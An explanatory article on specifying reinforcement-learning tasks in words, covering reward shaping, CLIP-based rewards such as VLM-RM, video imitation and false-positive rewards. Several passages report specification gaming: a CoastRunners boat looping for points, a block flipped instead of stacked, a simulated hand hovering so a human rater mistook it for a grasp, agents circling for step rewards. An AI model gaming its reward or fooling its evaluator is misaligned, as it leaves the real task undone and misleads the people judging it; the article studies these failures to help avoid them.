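# Specifying an agent's task in words instead of a reward function, and where text-conditioned policies fail

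## Background: from reward functions to written instructions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. For many tasks that are easy to describe in a sentence, such as "kneel" or "put the red block on the blue one", the reward function is hard to write correctly. Researchers have therefore built systems that start from a written description of the task. Some score the agent's behaviour against the text. Others generate a video of the task for the agent to imitate, or map the text and a camera image directly to movements. These systems are attractive because people who cannot program can set the task. How a system can fail depends on how it turns words into actions.

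### States, actions and returns

In CartPole, a standard benchmark, a cart runs along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent must keep the pole from falling. The state is everything that matters about the situation at one moment. In CartPole it consists of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or pushing it right. A policy, usually written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent usually receives a reward of 1 for every time step in which the pole stays near vertical, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far.

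The return is the sum of these rewards, with later ones counting for a little less:

$$g = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that drops the pole after 10 steps earns a return of about 9.6, and one that holds it up for 200 steps earns about 86.6. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return ("expected" because both the environment and the policy may involve chance). The agent is never instructed to balance the pole, but balancing it maximises the numerical rewards the agent receives.

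Often the agent observes only a camera image, so its observation differs from the state. A single image of CartPole shows the pole's angle but not how fast the pole is falling, so engineers commonly give the agent several consecutive frames.

CartPole is easy in one respect, since the agent gets a reward at every step. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that the true measure of success in a task is often sparse, such as 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by acting at random may never complete the task and get that reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. On an 8×8 grid, agents that received only the final reward succeeded in 2.3% of their last 100 training episodes, compared with 100% for agents given hand-made bonuses for intermediate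 steps. Adding such bonuses is called reward shaping, and experts mostly find them by trial and error. In a survey by Booth's group, cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the researchers and practitioners reported using manual trial and error to design rewards, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were suboptimal.

### How an agent maximises the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known documented failure. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and progress around the course gives no points directly. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught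 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by then, and they attribute the fault to the specification, since the learning algorithm in CoastRunners did what it was designed to do. A stronger algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would have missed, so a slightly wrong reward can do more harm as algorithms improve.

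For reward shaping there is a partial remedy, which Wang and colleagues trace to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Give every state a number Φ(s) for how promising it is, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′ equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole episode the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total bonus depends only on where the agent started, so it cannot make one policy better than another. A boat that circles back to the same place loses the bonus it gained on the way. Targets that reappear break this pattern because the boat gets new reward from them on every lap.

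The remedy does not, however, correct a mistake in the final reward. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, expecting the agent to lift the block onto a blue one, but the agent flipped the red block over instead. Replacing the formula with human judgement can also fail. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp. Any system that judges behaviour from images can be fooled in the same way.

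Language models can write reward functions, but someone still has to check them. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, had it write 16 candidate reward functions, and trained an agent on each. They then gave the model the training statistics of the best candidate and had it try again, for five rounds per search. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, the search selects candidates with a separate fitness function that measures success, so it requires a way to tell whether the agent has done the task. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, had GPT-4 write programs that recognise completed subtasks in images. First attempts were often wrong, so the researchers kept a program only if it detected success in two expert runs and rarely in 100 random ones. More recent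 models still write faulty reward functions. In the 2026 experiments of Wang and colleagues, one generated function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and solved the task about 5% of the time. A procedure that returned diagnostics to the language model raised average success on DoorKey from 58.3% to 97.6%. But when the one-shot and iterative versions were given the same initial guidance, none of six differences between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

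### Demonstrations and recorded data

Agents can also learn without any reward. In imitation learning, the agent learns to imitate an expert from demonstrations. OpenAI suggested this for CoastRunners because nearly all human players try to finish the race. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the action the expert took in each state. This requires a record of the expert's actions, which an ordinary video does not contain.

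Another version compares only the states that the two visit. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, state the aim as

$$\min_\pi \mathcal{D}(\rho^{\pi}, \rho^{E})$$

where ρ^π is the distribution of states that the policy visits, ρ^E is the expert's, and 𝒟 measures how far apart two distributions are. If an expert at CartPole keeps the pole within two degrees of vertical for 95% of the time, the imitator should do so too, by whatever pushes achieve it. This is the version that matters when the "expert" is a generated video.

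Learning methods also differ in whether the agent can try actions while it learns. In standard reinforcement learning it can, and it corrects a bad guess about an action as soon as it takes that action. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, sometimes with a reward. The recorded behaviour need not have been purposeful. Learning from such data is cheap and safe because no untrained robot has to act. But where the data contain no example of an action, the agent has to extrapolate, and it finds out whether it was right only after deployment. This distinction is independent of the one between imitating an expert and maximising a reward, since an agent can do either from a fixed recording or with fresh practice.

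### Comparing words with pictures

To judge a picture by a sentence, a computer needs both in a comparable form. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose a text has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and an image has the embedding (2, 1, 2). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1·2 + 2·1 + 2·2 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3·3), or about 0.89. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, which is its maximum, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling either vector doesn't change the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

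The numbers mean something only because of how the encoders learn. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, which they trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training is contrastive. The computer takes a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the similarity of every image with every caption, N² values in all. It then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false ones less so. For image i, with s_ij its similarity to caption j, the quantity to reduce is

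$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

and a matching term asks, for each caption, which image belongs to it. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how sharply differences count. At the starting value of 0.07, a caption whose similarity is higher by 0.1 comes out about four times as probable. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion comparisons per batch.

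Captions on the internet cover far more than any list of categories a research team could draw up, so CLIP is useful for tasks that nobody had in mind when training it. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, it matched the accuracy of a well-known network without seeing any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on. Later work on agents also uses SigLIP, another image-and-text encoder, and InternVideo2, which embeds whole video clips and so can reflect motion.

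The fraction in the formula does not change if every similarity in the batch rises by the same amount. Training therefore determines only which captions fit a picture better than others, and no particular cosine value marks a true match. This is enough for choosing the best of ten captions, but it makes it hard to tell from a single score whether a robot has finished kneeling. It also allows a modality gap, a systematic distance between the embeddings of texts and those of the images they describe.

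### Generating a video from text

A text-to-video diffusion model learns to remove noise from video. In *Video Diffusion Models* (Ho, Salimans and colleagues, 2022), each training step mixes a real video x with random noise ε to give z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, where t runs from 0 (almost pure video) to 1 (almost pure noise). A neural network receives the noisy video, the noise level and an embedding c of the caption, and predicts ε. The training loss is the squared error of this prediction. To make a new video, the computer starts with pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, keeping the desired caption fixed, until a clean clip remains. Ho and colleagues trained on short clips of around 16 frames and extended them piece by piece. More recent systems are faster and produce sharper video. *LTX-Video* (2025) describes a model that does most of the denoising on a compressed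 representation of the video and can start from a given first frame as well as from text. Starting from a given frame is useful for a robot, because the frame can be the view from its own camera.

Left to itself, a diffusion model may follow the caption only loosely. The standard correction is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for images. During training they blank out the caption at random, with a fixed probability, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the text and without it. During generation they run the network both ways and combine the results:

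$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

The right-hand side equals ε(z,c) + w(ε(z,c) − ε(z)). The difference in brackets is the text's contribution. ε(z,c) already includes it once, and the formula adds w times more. If the network predicts 0.5 for some pixel with the text and 0.3 without it, then w = 2 gives 0.5 + 2·0.2 = 0.9, while w = 0 leaves the prediction at 0.5. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) calls w the guidance scale.

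The formula follows from Bayes' rule. For a given caption, the probability of a picture given the caption, divided by the picture's overall probability, is proportional to the probability of the caption given the picture. Guidance therefore favours pictures from which one could guess the caption. Ho and Salimans note that with real, imperfect networks there need not be a classifier for which this holds exactly. In practice, a higher w gives samples of better quality and less variety. An agent that needs one clear example to imitate doesn't need the variety, but w doesn't affect whether its body could perform the movement in the video. The formula can be used with any network that can make its prediction both with and without the text, not just networks that generate pictures.

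### Four routes from a sentence to a policy

There are four ways to use these parts to turn a prompt, the sentence describing the task, into a policy. They differ in what one must collect beforehand and in how much training remains once the prompt is given.

The smallest change to ordinary reinforcement learning is to replace only the source of the reward. A vision-language model, which is trained on images or videos together with text, scores the agent's behaviour against the prompt. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) use CLIP's cosine similarity between the prompt and an image of the current state as the reward. This needs no demonstrations or labelled data from the task, only the pretrained model and an environment that can run for a long time and produce images. However, each new prompt requires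 a full training run, during which the encoder must process the agent's observations. Because the agent is still maximising a number, it can also find behaviour that scores highly without fulfilling the instruction. Such a score is called a false positive reward.

A system can also generate a video of the task and have the agent imitate it, instead of scoring what the agent does. The video doesn't specify actions, so the agent must work out which ones to take. The data and training this requires vary a good deal between systems. Sikchi and colleagues describe the earlier system GenRL as training its video generator on unlabelled footage from the agent's environment, then training a new policy for each prompt inside a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Their own system, RLZero, needs a dataset of transitions without rewards and a behaviour foundation model,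 which is a set of policies pretrained on such data. Given a prompt, it generates a video and calculates which policy to use, with no further training. Sikchi and colleagues argue that a reward model can be hacked, whereas imitating a given video has a unique solution. But that solution is only as good as the video, and they acknowledge that generated frames can be noisy or show something the agent cannot do.

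A generated video can also serve as a plan. A second network, an inverse dynamics model, infers which action leads from each frame to the next, and the robot executes those actions in order. The system needs no training after it receives the prompt, but it takes time to generate a video for each new task. The inverse dynamics model must first learn from recordings that include the actions, and according to Sikchi and colleagues, the video generator often needs labelled trajectories from the robot's own setting as well. They also object that, as of 2024, such systems produced open-loop sequences, which the robot executes without adjusting to what happens on the way.

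The last of the four approaches uses no scores or videos and trains one network to map the instruction and the camera images directly to actions. Such a network is called a vision-language-action model and is usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. It is trained by a form of imitation learning on instructions paired with recorded trajectories that carry them out, in the hope that the policy will generalise to related instructions. Once trained, it needs nothing further when a prompt arrives and can react to every new image. It needs more labelled data than the other three approaches, because people have to produce the behaviour and describe it in words. Sikchi and colleagues considered this impractical to scale, since people would have to repeat the work in every new domain.

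## VLM-RM: a simulated humanoid trained on one sentence

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used the simplest form of scoring behaviour against a text. They trained a simulated humanoid with CLIP's similarity score as the only reward, without first training CLIP on robots. For kneeling, the whole specification was the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling". They called the method VLM-RM, short for a vision-language model used as a reward model, and the humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried. They attributed the failures to known limits of the models of the time and expected larger models to overcome most of them, a prediction that can be partly tested against later work.

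### From a rendered image to a reward

CLIP's text encoder embeds the prompt once, before training. As the agent acts, the simulator renders an image of each state, and CLIP's image encoder embeds that image. The reward for the state is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. The agent receives this reward at every step, so the best policy takes up the pose described in the prompt quickly and holds it.

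The learning algorithms are standard. For CartPole, which has two actions, Rocamonde and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return from each action. A humanoid's actions are continuous, because its joints accept any amount of force within a range, so there is no list of actions to compare. For the humanoid they used soft actor-critic (SAC), in which one network chooses the action and others estimate how good it is.

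Both algorithms learn from a store of past transitions, which makes it practical to run a large encoder alongside them. New transitions are stored without rewards. CLIP then processes their images in batches, 3,200 at a time for the humanoid, and the rewards are added before the algorithm learns from those transitions. Each humanoid run took 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps, with rendering and CLIP spread over four GPUs.

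### Goal-baseline regularisation

The floor, background and camera angle in an image of a kneeling humanoid also affect the image's embedding. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore proposed an optional correction that uses a second prompt, the baseline, to describe the setting without the task. For the humanoid, the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

Let **b**, **g** and **s** be the embeddings of the baseline, the goal prompt and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through **b** and **g**. The corrected reward is

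$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\big\|^2$$

where proj_L **s** is the point on the line closest to **s**. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the formula moves the image's embedding towards the line before measuring its distance from the goal. The step from **s** to the line is at a right angle to the line, so by Pythagoras' theorem the formula splits into two penalties:

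$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\|\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\|^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\|\mathbf{s}-\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}\|^2$$

The first penalty measures how far the image is from the goal along the direction from baseline to goal. The second measures all its other differences from the goal, and it shrinks as α rises. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, and at α = 1 the second penalty is zero.

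In a small example, **b** = (1, 0, 0), **g** = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a state close to the goal has the embedding **s** = (0.8, 0.36, 0.48), and an image of the neutral state has exactly the embedding **b**. Without regularisation, the near-goal state earns 0.8·0.8 + 0.6·0.36 = 0.856 and the neutral state earns 0.8, a gap of 0.056. With full projection, **s** moves to (0.872, 0.384, 0), which is 64% of the way from **b** to **g**. Its squared distance to the goal is then about 0.052, so the reward is 1 − 0.026 = 0.974. The neutral state is already on the line and still earns 0.8, so the gap grows to about 0.174, three times as large. Without projection, the near-goal state's reward was 0.118 lower because the state lies off the line, mostly due to its third coordinate, and so most of its progress didn't show in the reward.

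However, the third coordinate may matter. With full projection, the reward depends only on how much more the image resembles the goal text than the baseline text. For **s** that difference is 0.856 − 0.8 = 0.056. An image with the embedding (0, 0.093, 0.996) has similarities of 0.056 and 0, so it gets the same reward, 0.974, although it resembles neither text. If the third coordinate recorded whether the knees touch the floor, the agent would get no reward for putting them there. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledged that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant. They tuned α and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

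The example also favours the method, because it places the neutral image exactly on the line. Given the modality gap, real images will normally lie off the line. If two images are equally far from it, changing α does not change the difference between their rewards, so regularisation helps only when the irrelevant part of the embedding varies from one state to another.

### Why the rendering matters

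Rocamonde and colleagues first tested the reward in CartPole and in MountainCar, where a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. They removed the rule that ends an episode early. Under that rule, a CartPole agent would have learned to balance the pole from any positive reward, because it would collect more reward in longer episodes.

In CartPole, the CLIP reward peaked when the pole was upright, and α made little difference. In the standard MountainCar, which has very plain graphics, the reward was highest in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere, and no agent learned the task. When the researchers gave the car and the mountain realistic textures and also used regularisation, the reward rose towards the summit much as the hill does. Agents in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar succeeded 100% of the time for most values of α. The researchers think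 the textures helped because realistic images are closer to the ones CLIP was trained on.

The results for the humanoid were similar. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%.

In *GROVE*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained a humanoid to bow with VLM-RM. Thirty people rated how well the motions fulfilled their instructions on a scale from 0 to 10. Bowing averaged 1.7 with the original textures and 3.5 with improved ones, so realism helped but did not produce a good bow. To avoid using the simulator's images at all, they then trained a small network on 1.7 million rendered frames. It takes the humanoid's joint angles and predicts the embedding that a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, would give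 to a high-quality rendering of the same pose. In a separate comparison, on a humanoid whose low-level controller had already learned from human motion, this change alone raised the completion score from 6.1 to 6.8. Their full system scored 6.3 on bowing, but it also uses a reward function written by a language model, so the improvement can't be attributed to realism alone.

More abstract images are harder still. *ARM-FM* (2025) applied a CLIP reward with goal-baseline regularisation to DoorKey and two other grid worlds, in which a red triangle represents the agent. The prompts explained the symbols, yet the agents made no progress on any of the three tasks. The paper attributes this to the abstract graphics and CLIP's weak spatial reasoning. The prompts may also have contributed, since one describes an agent that "has picked up both keys, opened both doors", and a single image gives only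 indirect evidence of what the agent did earlier. *RoboCLIP* (2023), which scores whole videos, likewise concludes that text can generate useful rewards only where the environment looks like the model's training data.

### Eight poses and one rater

The humanoid simulator has a built-in reward for standing up but none for the other poses, so a person had to judge the results. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the policies with the largest public CLIP model and no regularisation. They used the first prompt they wrote for each task.

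| Pose | Success rate | What the rater required |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% | Both knees on the floor, in balance |
| Lotus position | 100% | Seated, knees on the floor facing outwards, feet facing inwards |
| Standing up | 100% | Standing without falling |
| Arms raised | 100% | Standing with both arms up |
| Side splits | 100% | On the floor with legs stretched out |
| Hands on hips | 64% | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest |
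| Arms crossed | 0% | Arms crossed, with hands merely touching not enough |
| Standing on one leg | 0% | Only one leg touching the floor, in balance |

One of the paper's authors rated the episodes. He watched 100 per task and estimated whether the humanoid held the pose for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the steps, so kneeling for 50 steps and then falling over could count the same as kneeling throughout. The paper's appendix instead sets the threshold at more than 50 steps, so episodes rated at exactly 50 would fail. With only one rater, there was no way to check whether another person would have agreed. Rocamonde and colleagues called the protocol "very basic" and possibly biased, and they published videos so that readers could judge the results.

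Each success rate also describes only the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. The runs began from different random starting points, and the researchers saved the policy every 128,000 steps, which gives roughly 78 versions per run. The selection used no human labels, so it did not favour policies that looked good to the rater. It may even have made the test harder, since a policy that exploited CLIP's mistakes would also have scored highly. But all 100 kneeling episodes came from one policy, so the 100% success rate does not show how many of the four runs learned to kneel.

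The researchers offered different explanations for the three weak results. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet, and in that case no encoder could fix the problem. Hands on hips and arms crossed both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspected that CLIP could not detect such small differences in pose. Further work on the prompts and training settings brought no major improvement.

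Regularisation did not help with these three tasks either. Results at α = 0.2 were about the same as without it, and they were worse at 0.4 and 0.6. The baseline may be partly responsible. For hands on hips, the goal prompt was "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips", while the baseline was "a humanoid robot". The direction between them therefore includes standing up as well as the position of the hands. A baseline that already mentioned standing might have isolated the hands, but the paper lists the same baseline for every humanoid task.

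### Do larger models remove the failures?

The best evidence for the researchers' prediction is their own comparison of four CLIP models on the kneeling task. Policies trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, and those trained with the largest, ViT-bigG-14, succeeded every time. They also compared the rewards directly with human labels, using a measure called EPIC distance. For this task it reduces to

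$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation, over a set of images, between the CLIP reward and a label of 1 for kneeling or 0 for not kneeling. Perfect agreement gives 0 and no correlation gives about 0.71. The distance fell steadily as the models grew, with no jump at the point where the agents began to succeed. A success rate of 0% can therefore hide a reward that is nearly good enough, which leaves some hope for crossed arms.

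This result covers only one pose, with two runs per model. The labelled images all came from a training run that used the largest model, so the smaller models may have been scored on situations their own agents rarely reached. *MVR* (2026) uses VLM-RM as a baseline with a ViT-H-14 encoder, to match the size of its own video encoder. The 2023 humanoid never learned to kneel with an encoder of that size, so a weak result for this baseline would not show what VLM-RM can do with a larger one.

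Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, found a similar trend in a simulated home where an agent had to find, lift and move objects. Their reward uses the fraction from CLIP's training formula to compute the probability that an image matches the requested goal rather than the others on a list. It gives 1 if that probability exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The simulator could check whether the agent had succeeded, so the result did not depend on a human rater. As the encoders grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), both the rewards and the agents trained on them improved. In a second environment, where agents opened apps on an emulated phone, prompts that described the finished state, for example as a screenshot of the app, worked better than commands to open it, probably because they are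 more like captions.

Larger models have improved much less at recognising poses such as crossed arms, which depend on how the parts of a body are arranged, than at finding a named object, which mostly requires recognising what is in the picture. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested ten CLIP-type encoders on pairs of images that differ in one of nine kinds of visual detail. Larger models and more training data helped with only two of them, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The largest encoder, with about 5 billion parameters, matched 33% of the pairs correctly overall, while a SigLIP model less than a fifth of its size matched 38%. On position and relations between objects, the largest encoder matched 27%. Each kind of detail had only 15 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the results don't suggest that size alone was solving the problem.

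The likely cause is CLIP's training data. *UniPose* (2024) points out that CLIP learns from captions, which describe images only coarsely, whereas a network trained to locate joints has to learn the details that CLIP misses. For example, a caption for a photograph of someone standing rarely mentions where their hands are. If this explanation is right, a bigger encoder trained on the same captions would be unlikely to learn those details either.

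Newer models still have some of this weakness. *PRIMA* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, two generative VLMs that answer in text instead of returning a similarity score, recognise body language in video. Both models did better in every comparison when the video showed a skeleton drawn over the person, so they were not getting all the information about the body from the plain image. Training on pose data reduced the problem. Qwen3-VL then improved by 6.5 percentage points on crossed legs without any skeleton in the input, though it got slightly worse at recognising behaviours that depend on fine hand movements. The study did not use these models to train an agent, but its results suggest that better data can fix part of what Rocamonde and colleagues hoped larger models would fix.

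Another advantage of generative models is that they can compare several frames and follow a description of the steps. *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 4,000 videos of tasks in a virtual home, Minecraft and the real world. GPT-4o, CLIP and a video version of CLIP all recognised objects well. Only GPT-4o performed noticeably above a trivial level on tasks where the order of steps mattered, and it was still far from reliable.

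Generative models that describe each frame in words are also slow. *Reward-Zero* (2026) compared this captioning method with a small CLIP encoder on 18 transitions in which an agent moved closer to its goal. CLIP judged 13 correctly and the best versions of the captioning method judged 12, a negligible difference. But CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame and the captioning method about 2 seconds. At those speeds, scoring the 10 million steps of one humanoid run one at a time would take 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with captions. Processing many frames in parallel would shorten both.

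Scoring each episode only once, at the end, takes fewer VLM calls. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs this way on 2,831 robot videos with human-checked scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average and GPT-5 by 0.81. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a smaller average error than the 4-billion version, 0.89 against 1.03, but training the larger one on robot videos with examples of failure cut its error to 0.67, the lowest of all. The off-the-shelf models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

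Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 5% and 10% of trials. Training with rewards from a person raised this to 75% and 90%. The policy reached only 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, and 50% and 80% with rewards from the specially trained Qwen model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the differences between the human and Gemini rewards are too large to attribute to chance.

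The 2023 prediction was partly right. Larger encoders made kneeling learnable, but the right training data has helped more reliably than size with fine details of pose and with judging real robots. Rocamonde and colleagues also warned that a short prompt may leave out part of what the person wants, a problem they did not expect better models to remove. They recommended independent monitoring of agents trained this way, and left open how reliable these rewards remain when an agent optimises against them.

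## False positives in vision-language rewards

A reward model can also produce false negatives, giving almost no reward to a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one attempt) that fulfils the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives are more common and more harmful. Their experiments support the claim about harm better than the claim about frequency. Robot experiments from 2026 found similar harm with much newer reward models.

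### Worse than no reward model

Huang and colleagues used three environments that reward the agent only for reaching its goals. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote 97 instructions by hand to guide the agent. In a Minigrid task, the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order in a nine-room maze. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the instructions guided the agent towards mining a diamond.

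A reward model compared the agent's behaviour with one instruction at a time. The researchers tested Pixl2R, which uses only the latest frame, and ELLM-, which uses several. Both used CLIP and cosine similarity, and were trained further on expert trajectories from the same games (about 80,000 examples each for Minigrid and Crafter, and 300 for Montezuma's Revenge). For comparison, the researchers trained agents with DEIR, an exploration bonus that rewards new observations and uses no text.

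In Minigrid, the text-based rewards Pixl2R and ELLM- did worse than no extra reward. On a score that combines success rates over the subtasks, Pixl2R reached 12.4 and ELLM- 19.4, compared with 24.9 for an agent with no extra reward and 55.5 for DEIR. Averaged over the three environments, Pixl2R scored 49% below DEIR and ELLM- 41% below. Errors in the reward account for only part of this gap. The Crafter instructions were also a poor guide, since they didn't cover what to do when zombies attack.

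### How cosine similarity rewards the wrong behaviour

*FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings that CLIP-like models treat a caption much like a bag of words. Such a model can recognise a person and a hat in a picture but miss that the person is wearing the hat. For the same reason, the embeddings of "Do A then B" and "Do B then A" are extremely close.

A simplified model shows how this affects a reward. Let the embeddings of subtasks A and B be perpendicular unit vectors **a** and **b**, and suppose the encoder represents a sequence by adding its parts. If the instruction is to do A and then B, doing them in the wrong order gives **b** + **a**, which equals **a** + **b**, so the similarity is still a perfect 1. An agent that does only A has the embedding **a**, whose similarity to the full instruction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If **a** and **b** instead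 have a similarity of 0.5, as they might when both subtasks take place in the same room, doing only A gives about 0.87. Real encoders are less crude, but their errors also make the reward too high.

Huang and colleagues tested for these errors by corrupting matched pairs of trajectories and instructions. They played trajectories backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two joined subtasks, and cut one subtask out of the trajectory while leaving it in the instruction. The corrupted pairs should have scored low, but the models gave them high scores in all three environments, even though the training data included similar corrupted pairs as negative examples.

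The same errors appeared during reinforcement learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards over large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. Pixl2R and ELLM- made this worse by adding up the similarity scores for the current instruction and moving on to the next one when the total reaches 2. An agent that stays where the score is 0.5 reaches that total in four steps, even if it has done nothing the instruction asks for.

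It is less clear whether false positives are the more common error. In Minigrid, the researchers also saw many cases where the agent reached the goal but the reward model failed to detect it. They attributed these misses to the abstract graphics.

### Which error does more harm

To compare the two errors directly, Huang and colleagues gave Pixl2R access to the game's internal state, so that it made no mistakes, and then added mistakes. One version left out x% of the correct rewards. The other kept all the correct rewards and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. However, the two percentages don't measure the same amount of error, because a map has far more locations than subgoals.

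A second experiment, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, is easier to interpret. All the agents in the table had an exploration bonus called RND. Learning speed is the area under the learning curve, so higher is better.

| Reward for following instructions | Learning speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small rewards for coming near a subgoal | 0.183 | 73.3% |
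| Subgoals rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Giving an agent no instruction reward is equivalent to using a reward model that misses every success. Replacing perfect rewards with none hurt performance only a little, while false positives did far more damage. The agents that could collect rewards in any order kept trying to carry out the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. But missed successes did little harm partly because exploration alone works well in these rooms. Without the exploration bonus, agents with no instruction reward never succeeded and agents with a perfect one always did.

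The paper also offers a theoretical argument, based on a framework that Cheng and colleagues published in 2021. It treats the extra reward as an estimate h(s) of how much reward the agent can still collect from state s. V\*(s) is the true value of that state under the best policy π\*, and Ṽ\*(s) is the best value available once the extra reward has been added. The shortfall of a learned policy π then has two parts. One comes from incomplete training, and the other, the bias, comes from h. The bias is at most a constant times

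$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}(\lambda\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the estimate gets more weight. Underestimates increase the first sum, which covers the states that the best policy visits. That sum has a ceiling, because h cannot fall below zero. Overestimates increase the second sum, which covers the states that the learner itself visits. If overrated states attract the learner, it visits them more often and the sum grows further.

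This makes the asymmetry plausible but doesn't prove it. The argument compares upper limits on the bias, and the actual bias may be well below them. The proof also assumes that underestimates never increase the second sum, but they can. If h is correct two steps before the goal but zero one step before it, nothing is overestimated, yet h exceeds Ṽ\* at the earlier state because the extra reward that should have followed is missing.

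### Why rare successes make most rewards false

Before training, Huang and colleagues measured the precision of their reward models on test data, meaning the share of positive judgements that were correct. For Crafter it was about 98%, yet the agents still learned badly. The researchers blame situations that the test data did not cover. Precision also falls when success is rare, as it is early in training. The 98% figure may be too high, because with the recall that the paper reports, it implies an F1 score of 0.98, while the printed scores are 0.85 and 0.76.

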